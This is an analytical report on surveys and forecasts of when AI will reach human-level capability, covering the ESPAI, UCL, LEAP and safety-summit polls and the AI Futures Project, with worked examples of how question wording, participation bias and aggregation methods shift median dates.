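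Seventy per cent of participants thought that society should give AI safety research more priority than it had at the time, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. The question defined this as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. It didn't mention anything society would have to give up, so it was easy to say yes. Opinion was much more divided on the speed of AI progress, where the choice was harder. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% faster.

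Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's argument that an advanced AI may carry out a request to the letter and still produce something nobody wanted. In 2023, 54% of participants considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Russell's complaint about the missing response to an announced arrival applies rather well here, because the people who could do the work agreed that it was important and hard but did not put it first. A reasonable defence of their answer is that the work should wait until the right kind of machine is easier to recognise.

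Most of the surveyed researchers (61%) thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for the choices of typical leading AI systems.

### A survey about worries instead of dates

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) did not ask for dates or probabilities of catastrophe. Its main question was an open one: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, at University College London, objects to treating researchers as oracles. The team believes that asking people for the probability of a catastrophe conceals how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for anyone who would describe the risks differently.

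The team drew its sample from researchers who had written AI papers posted to a large preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. The sample includes social scientists who study AI, scientists who only apply it, and researchers at companies. The team invited 99,516 people in June and July 2024, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the questionnaire. The analysed responses came from 4.3% of the people invited, a much smaller share than in any ESPAI wave.

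Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the survey team, answered the title question with "our survey suggests not".

Respondents were asked for only one worry, so their answers don't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction may still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. The ESPAI participants ranked their concerns similarly. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion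 followed with 79%. Both surveys suggest that most researchers worry chiefly about what people will do with AI, and that many would not rule out a far worse outcome.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It put "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. The category for unspecified safety fears includes a respondent who wrote that AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", which is close to the subject of this report. The five categories add up to at most 12%, and probably less, since one answer could count in up to three categories. That is still a small minority, but even the most common worry reached only 11%.

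O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI is inevitable. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The question did not define AGI or specify a date, so the answers cannot confirm or contradict a forecast of 2047. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

The surveys give mixed support to the claim that AI researchers broadly share one view. Grace and colleagues write that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". The ESPAI answers support this if it means that many researchers give the risk a higher probability than they would accept for, say, an aircraft crash, but the London survey is evidence against it if it means that the risk is on their minds. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether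 AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. In a survey of 475 members of the AAAI, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

These results can all be true because the surveys asked different questions of different groups. Any claim about what AI researchers believe therefore needs to include the wording of the question. The London team is right that headline medians hide disagreement, but Grace and colleagues report a wide range of views on almost every question and treat that range as one of their findings.

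### The charge that the survey exaggerates risk

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, argues that merely asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to the 2023 wave, but declined to take part after reading the questions because many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

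One objection is that the wording pushes up respondents' answers. Another is that people like Dietterich drop out, leaving a sample that is more worried than the field. This second problem, called participation bias, could in principle be enormous. Only 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and 58% of those gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the people who did not reply would have given that answer, to 94%, if all of them would have. Only evidence about the people who did not reply can narrow this range.

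Grace and colleagues used public records to check whether respondents differed from non-respondents. They compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, citations, type of employer and the year they began a PhD. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

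An imbalance among respondents skews the results only if the missing people would have answered differently. In most cases, Grace and colleagues found no significant link between these traits and answers about the date or outcome of HLMI. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field, so their underrepresentation could not change the totals much. People who studied in Asia expect HLMI sooner, so the shortage of respondents there should make the published date slightly too late. A rough correction makes it less than a year earlier.

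The next check was whether the survey had attracted mainly enthusiasts and campaigners, many of whom should already have thought hard about the subject. Only 7.6% of participants had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so committed believers are unlikely to have dominated the sample. The check doesn't rule out a smaller bias, because "a great deal" was the top answer on the scale and nobody knows what the non-respondents would have chosen. If only 2% of them had thought a great deal about HLMI, the sample would still be tilted towards people who had.

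People who opened the questionnaire and then left, as Dietterich may have done, are easier to account for. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it answered nothing. Even if all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, counting them would lower the share at 5% or above only from 58% to about 49%. Few people dropped out later, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

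So the demographic differences that the tests could measure are too small to explain the results. But the tests cannot rule out a difference in opinion unrelated to age, employer or citations. Two professors in the same department, with similar careers, may disagree about whether HLMI is worth discussing, and the one who thinks it a waste of time is surely less likely to spend 16 minutes on it, even for $50. Public records don't show this kind of difference. A better test would be to pay a small random sample of non-respondents much more and see whether their answers differed. Müller and Bostrom's similar attempt brought in only three answers.

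The wording of the questions would affect the answers even if the sample were perfect. The survey's four questions about the worst outcomes got broadly similar answers, which is some evidence that the wording made little difference. But all four mention human extinction, so they can't show how people would answer without that prompt. People who have to divide 100% among five listed outcomes may also feel they should give each one a little, and 5% is about the smallest round number that comes to mind. Grace and colleagues themselves cite Karger and colleagues (2023), who found that the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but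 nobody has shown this for the ESPAI questions. The open question in the London survey avoids suggesting an answer, but the responses show only what people think of first.

The criticism in Scientific American is about risk, but self-selection could also distort the dates. Researchers who find talk of human-level machines silly have a reason to close the questionnaire, and they would presumably have given a very late date or "never", so the published 2047 may be too early. The shortage of industry respondents could have the opposite effect, because the company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw fewer obstacles to automating research than the academics did. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in dates between industry and academia, but most industry researchers do not work at the few companies building the most advanced models.

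## How separate answers become one median year

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, each participant who got the HLMI question gave three numbers. Grace and colleagues combined 1,714 of these sets into one probability curve, which reaches 50% in 2047, whether or not any participant gave that year. Building the curve requires several choices, and some of them move the date by decades.

### Two ways to ask for a date

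Each participant answered either fixed-probabilities questions, which ask for years, or fixed-years questions, which ask for probabilities, throughout the survey. (The fixed-years questions about HLMI stopped at 40 years, although those about other milestones usually went to 50. The 40 was a slip in the 2016 questionnaire, which the team kept so that the surveys would stay comparable.)

The two formats give different results, even though each collects three points on a person's probability curve. Someone who expects a 50% chance in 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years. In 2023, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but the median probability for HLMI within 20 years was only 30%. When Grace and colleagues built a separate curve for each format, the fixed-probabilities curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-years curve after 34 years, in 2057.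 This difference is larger than the thirteen years the overall forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

Question format also affected the answers in the first survey. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent to one format expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 40 years, and the median respondent to the other gave it a 30% chance within 40 years. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) note in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that forecasting researchers had seen such differences before but had no clear guidance on which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues therefore averaged over both, and the later surveys do the same.

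Nobody has shown why the two formats produce different answers. The fixed-probabilities question may imply that the event will eventually become likely. A sceptic has to type "never" there into a box meant for a number, whereas in the fixed-years format they can enter 0%. At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave HLMI a 0% chance of arriving within ten years.

### Fitting a curve to three points

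Grace and colleagues cleaned up the answers before averaging them. If a respondent had typed 2033 where the form asked for a number of years, the team changed it to 10. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

Three points are not enough to combine people who answered different questions. One person has given a probability for 2043 and another a year for 90%, so there is nothing to average until each has a complete curve. Grace and colleagues drew these curves from the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years as

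F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

where Γ(k) is the same integral taken from zero to infinity, so that the curve starts at 0 and climbs towards 1.

The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis. Doubling it doubles the time taken to reach any given probability, so a median of 20 years becomes 40. The shape, *k*, controls how the chance is spread over time. If *k* is 1, the chance of the event happening in a given year, if it has not happened already, stays constant, as in radioactive decay. If *k* is above 1, that chance starts low and rises. If *k* is below 1, it is highest at the start and then falls, which leaves a long tail of late dates.

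For each respondent, a computer searches for the *k* and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

Each *p* is a probability from the respondent's answers, and each *t* is the matching number of years. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI in 2023. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% for the same years.

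The fit is worse for other respondents, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked the 2023 fits and found that more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent had put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which reduced the remaining doubt from one in ten to one in five thousand. This happens partly because squared error counts a gap of five percentage points as equally bad near 50% and near 99%. When a gamma curve cannot match all three answers, minimising squared error tends to fit two of them closely and miss the third by a wide margin.

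Gamma curves also always rise towards 100%, so they cannot level off at 80% for a respondent who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do every task.

### Averaging the curves

The aggregate forecast is the plain average of the individual curves. For each future year, we add up everyone's probability that the event has happened by then and divide by the number of people:

F_avg(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

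The year in which this average reaches 50% need not be the middle respondent's, as an invented example with three people shows.

| Chance that the event has happened within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Ben | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Chloe | 0% | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Average | 5% | 24% | 45% | 63% |

Ana's median is 25 years, Ben's is 50, and Chloe's is more than 100, so the median of the three medians is 50 years. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a median of about 64 years. The average probability is 45% after 50 years and 63.3% after 100. If it rises in a straight line between those points, the 5-point increase needed to reach 50% is 5/18.3 of the total increase, which takes about 14 of the 50 years.

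The extra 14 years come from Chloe's answers. At 50 years she is 45 points below Ben, while Ana is only 30 points above him, so Chloe lowers the average more than Ana raises it. The median doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from the middle one. If Chloe became certain that the event would never happen and answered 0% throughout, the average would cross 50% at about 72 years. If she agreed with Ben instead, it would cross at about 42. The median would stay at 50 years in both cases.

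At earlier dates, averaging raises the probability instead. At 25 years the average is 24% and Ben's figure is 20%, because Ana's probability is further above Ben's than Chloe's is below it. An averaged curve is therefore usually flatter than the middle respondent's, with more probability on both very early and very late dates.

Averaging people's years would be much worse. If Chloe wrote "never" and we recorded it as 100 million years, the average of the three medians would be about 33 million years. This happens in the survey data, where Adamczewski reports that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was roughly 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

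The gamma curves matter more when the 50% point lies outside the dates that people were asked about. Among the fixed-years group, the average probability of HLMI was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40. A straight line between those two figures reaches 50% after about 35 years, and the fitted curves give 34, so the fitting makes little difference. For FAOL, the same group's average was only 24.7% at 50 years, the last date on the form. Beyond that date the curves are extrapolations, and the formula behind them was not chosen for its accuracy in the twenty-second century.

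### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

The event a survey asks about affects the median year far more than the question's format does. In 2023 the aggregate forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
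|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

Since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, but the survey puts it two generations later. Respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people. It assigned those people at random, so the gap must come from the questions.

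The questions differ in several ways at once, and *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by a former employee of AI Impacts, goes through the possible explanations. One is that people asked about FAOL may have allowed for a war or a collapse, which the HLMI question told people to ignore. The 2023 answers make this unlikely to be the main cause. Fixed-years respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years and FAOL 12.3%. If that instruction were the only difference, respondents would have to think there was roughly a 65% chance of a major disruption to science within 20 years, because otherwise the undisrupted futures alone would give FAOL more than 12.3%. Few people are that pessimistic, and probably few read the instruction closely enough to adjust for it.

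Another explanation is that respondents took "full automation of labor" to mean the point when employers would actually replace their staff. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, thezvi similarly suggests that respondents may have expected humans to keep AI out of at least some jobs. However, the 2022 form included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, which appeared twice for people who got the occupation questions and once for people who got the HLMI question. The forecasts for particular jobs also look too early to include decades of delay from unions, regulators and reluctant customers. In 2016 the median respondent expected a 50% chance that machines could replace truck drivers within 10 years and retail salespeople within 13.5. Respondents may still have allowed for such delays in the last few jobs to be automated.

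Two results count against the plausible explanation that "task" suggests something done at a computer, while "occupation" brings lifting, walking and manual skill to mind. Before dating FAOL, participants named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. In 2023 the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, then management and the arts. If respondents had been thinking mainly of manual skill, they would surely have named more plumbers and electricians. And in 2016 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher within 50 years, compared with 40 years for HLMI. Respondents expected this one job to be automated later than "every task", although it is mostly desk work and they know exactly what it involves.

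That result fits two remaining explanations. People may think of a "task" as narrow and well specified, such as transcribing a recording, but think of an occupation as also including vague responsibilities that no list of tasks captures. The former AI Impacts employee's best guess is similar. Alternatively, people asked about HLMI may never have worked through what "every task" includes. The FAOL group had to consider a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher, and then think of an occupation even harder to automate. Their FAOL answers stayed close to their answers for that "final" occupation, with 2016 medians of 90 years for all occupations and 100 for the final one. The HLMI group had no such exercise and could answer from a general impression.

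The existing data can't separate these two explanations, because everyone who read the word "occupation" also worked through the list. A fairly simple experiment could separate them by asking two groups about all tasks and two about all occupations, and showing the list of jobs first to one group in each pair. If the list is responsible, both groups that saw it should give late dates, whichever word the question used. It would also help to ask some people both questions and have them explain any difference in their answers.

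Until someone does this, it is unclear which date better represents what researchers believe. Thezvi recommends using 2047 and treats 2116 as meaningless except for comparison with earlier surveys, arguing that a world with machines better at everything would not need another 69 years to become able to automate its last jobs. That is a good argument against holding both beliefs, but it doesn't show which one is mistaken. If HLMI respondents were picturing a long list of narrow tasks, their date is for something less than the machine that most people worry about, and the FAOL date may be the better one. But the FAOL forecast has varied widely between surveys, depends on fewer answers (774 in 2023), and lies far outside the fixed-years range. It probably supports no conclusion more precise than "not in this century, and perhaps never".

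### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and took the median of the individual curves instead of the average. He also used curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, and showed how widely individuals differ.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
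| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The case for pooling is largely about how people use the results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported a forecast, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one also gave the later FAOL date. He argues that if readers are going to remember a single number, it should reflect both questions. He is only moderately confident about this, and there are good reasons for doubt. The pooled date of 2073 doesn't answer either of the questions respondents were asked. More people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to make the two count equally, and a different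 weighting would give a different year. The biggest problem is that pooling hides how much the wording matters. Changing it moves the forecast by about 70 years, which is perhaps the most important thing to know about the forecast. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the two question formats, despite the large difference between them. This is fair, but it could equally be a reason to publish the results for each format separately too.

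Taking the median changes the dates considerably, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that it is an improvement. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the median curve is Ben's (5%, 20%, 50% and 80%). It is steeper than the average because it ignores how far the others are from the middle. The same thing happens with the real answers, which is why the pooled forecast in the table reaches 80% earlier than either of the forecasts that went into it. The median has the advantage that a few people who answer "never" or "next year" cannot move it far. Unlike the average, it also gives the same curve whether we combine the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

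A median can make a divided group look sure of itself. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found that one cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The median can jump from one cluster to the other when only a few people change sides. The average would stay close to the share of people in the high cluster, which arguably makes it a better summary of such a split.

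Some forecasters prefer to combine answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. Suppose two people answer 1% and 10%, and the lower answer then drops to 0.1%. The ordinary average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the forecast based on odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. That is sensible if the person who said 0.1% really knows something. But a single answer of exactly 0% forces the combined forecast to zero, however many people disagree, and many respondents did answer 0% or 100%. These answers could be replaced with less extreme numbers, such as 1% and 99%, but the result then depends heavily on the replacements, so Adamczewski rejected the method for a headline figure.

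The new curves fix the bad individual fits but make very little difference to the combined forecast. Most of the gamma fits were already acceptable. Adamczewski is highly confident that curves should pass through people's actual answers rather than override them, and this seems right. The method for drawing the curves is proprietary, which makes the analysis somewhat less transparent, although he has published the fitted curves and the rest of the code.

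He is most confident about showing the spread of individual views. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave a 1% to 60% chance of automation by 2048, and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. Earlier graphs showed a narrow band around the average. This band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, but a casual reader could easily take it for the range of expert opinion. It shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as ever. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph. Part of this spread comes from question wording, because the pooled data combines answers to different questions. It therefore overstates how much the researchers would disagree if they all answered the same one.

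### What to report with the date

Writers who repeat a survey's result can easily misstate its definitions. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although participants were told that deployment was not required. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describes FAOL as occurring when "an occupation" becomes fully automatable, which truck driving alone could satisfy, but the definition requires all occupations to be automatable.

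The abbreviation HLMI is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses it for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence. A writer who pairs the 2023 survey's figure of 2047 with Müller and Bostrom's easier definition reports a forecast that no group of researchers made, and makes the 2023 respondents sound more sceptical than they were. It is safest to copy the definition from the same questionnaire as the number.

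A careful account of the 2023 result also needs the date of the survey, the number of people who answered that particular question, the method of combining their answers, and some measure of disagreement. This fits into a short paragraph:

In October 2023, 1,714 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption to science. Averaging their probability curves gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Among those asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 2030 to 2073. A similar question about all occupations drew another 774 answers, which together gave a 50% chance by 2116.

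Adamczewski recommends that a one-line summary give the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance instead of the median year. On the original HLMI curve, those dates are 2031 and 2110.

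## Expert panels, safety specialists and forecasting groups

Most respondents differ from one ESPAI wave to the next, so a new median date doesn't by itself show that anyone has changed their mind. A standing panel mostly avoids this problem because its organisers question the same people for years. They also ask the panellists to write down their reasons. They can invite economists and policy specialists as well as people who build AI, although a hand-picked panel is not a random sample of any profession.

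### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly through 2028. At its first report, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and a sample of the American public.

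The institute found little sign that the economists were more sceptical than the industry staff. It compared the four groups of experts in pairs, question by question, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel can't show much about the views of the people closest to the most advanced models.

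Forecasts differed far more between individuals than between professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. It also reports that nearly all the forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

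*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares forecasts that the same people made in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. They forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Many individual forecasts changed more than the averages did, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a full level and 11% lowering theirs by that much. Surveys of two different groups would have shown only the small net change. The comparison covers 264 people from a panel of about 400, and those who missed one of the two waves may have changed their forecasts differently.

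### LEAP's date for AGI

In the later of those waves, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked two questions about AGI. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does.

For this question, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

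This threshold is harder than some others because the system has to beat a strong professional in every kind of desk job. It is easier in that the system doesn't have to do physical work and can cost more than the person it replaces, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper. A model that a company keeps for its own use would not count, however capable it was. A footnote from the institute describes the event as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is stricter than the 90th percentile, so the full definition is the better one to quote.

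The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

It would be easy to report this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the event does not happen this century. The overall chance by any year *t* is

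P(t) = 0.8 × F(t)

where *F(t)* is the chance by that year if the event happens before 2100.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% (2050) and 75% (2065), so a straight line between those points gives a date of about 2057. The actual date is probably a little earlier because the curve is flattening, taking 11 years to climb from 25% to 50% and then 15 years to reach 75%.

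The calculation is only approximate for another reason. It treats the medians as one person's beliefs, but the panelist in the middle on the first question need not be in the middle on the second. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 80% | 30% | 24% |
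| Third | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, although the middle panelist's overall answer is 50%. Rearranging the same numbers among the three panelists can lower that middle answer to 30%. As with Müller and Bostrom's poll, it would be better to combine each person's answers before taking the median.

Respondents in LEAP's next two waves, which ended in early July 2026, forecast what would follow if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. These waves produced no new date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of AI leading to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves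 policy and society less time to adapt, a worry much like Russell's.

In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies in that scenario to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently. The median expert gave growth of 10% or more only a one-in-ten chance. Growth of 5% would be a long boom, but less than one would expect two decades after an intelligence explosion. Many panelists apparently doubt that even very capable AI, whenever it arrives, would transform the world quickly.

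### A vote share mistaken for a probability

LEAP's first report originally misstated one of its broadest forecasts. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute had actually asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario over a moderate and a slow one as the best match for what had happened.

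A vote share is not a probability. A forecaster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through what this does to a forecast about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They also think the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really were rapid, and with 20% probability if it were not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

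23% × 90% + 77% × 20% ≈ 36%

The percentage of panelists who choose "rapid" differs from the probability that AI progress will be rapid. If the same person expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, their best single forecast depends on how the organisers score it. LEAP uses squared error, so the best forecast is the probability-weighted average, again about 36%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. The person's belief about AI is 23% under either rule.

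The question, with its three scenarios, ran to three and a half pages, and few people would work out what it was asking for in the middle of a survey. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Some panelists probably gave a vote share and others a probability, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

The institute corrected the three passages that used the figure. The report now describes it as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the original question to titotal by saying that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. It also pointed out that the report's main findings do not depend on this question, which is one of 18, and titotal accepts this. Both points are reasonable, but it would have been easy to follow titotal's suggestion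 and also ask experts for the probability of the rapid scenario, which is what readers most wanted to know.

The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this confusion because respondents estimate the probability of a majority rather than the size of a vote. But the 80% is the probability that experts will recognise AGI, which is slightly different from the probability that it will exist. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive this century, and thinks there is a 90% chance that a majority would acknowledge it if it did, should answer 81%. The institute also plans to survey the panel only through 2028, so the vote is hypothetical for nearly all the years in the forecast.

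### A poll of safety leaders

People who work on the risks of AI expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. Their median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 2031 to 2036. The latest answer was 2045, which is still earlier than the median LEAP expert's.

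AGI in this poll meant an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. As in the FAOL question, machines must be able to do a job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopts them. Several respondents wrote that including physical jobs made their dates later, one of them by one to three years.

The organisers also asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the median answer was 25%. Specialists who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25).

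The main objection to the poll is selection bias. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career preventing an AI catastrophe, and researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, are unlikely to attend a meeting about existential security. Critics also complained that the organisers had drawn attendees largely from one intellectual circle and had recommended memos by some of its most prominent members. One organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. That may well be true, but it does not answer the complaint about the guest list. The organisers also warn that the sample probably leans towards people already convinced that the risks deserve attention.

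None of this proves that 2033 is wrong. Some of these people presumably chose their work because they noticed the evidence before others did. But the 59 estimates are not independent, because they come from colleagues who read the same authors and discuss the same arguments. This shared background probably explains the narrow spread of their answers as much as any real predictability of AGI does.

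### A forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts partly on an explicit model and revises them every few months. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that all of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

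The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. This milestone, which it calls top-expert-dominating AI, is much closer to superintelligence than the automation of AI research.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic from five days earlier. METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. In their most aggressive model forecast from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

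They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
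| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained from each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

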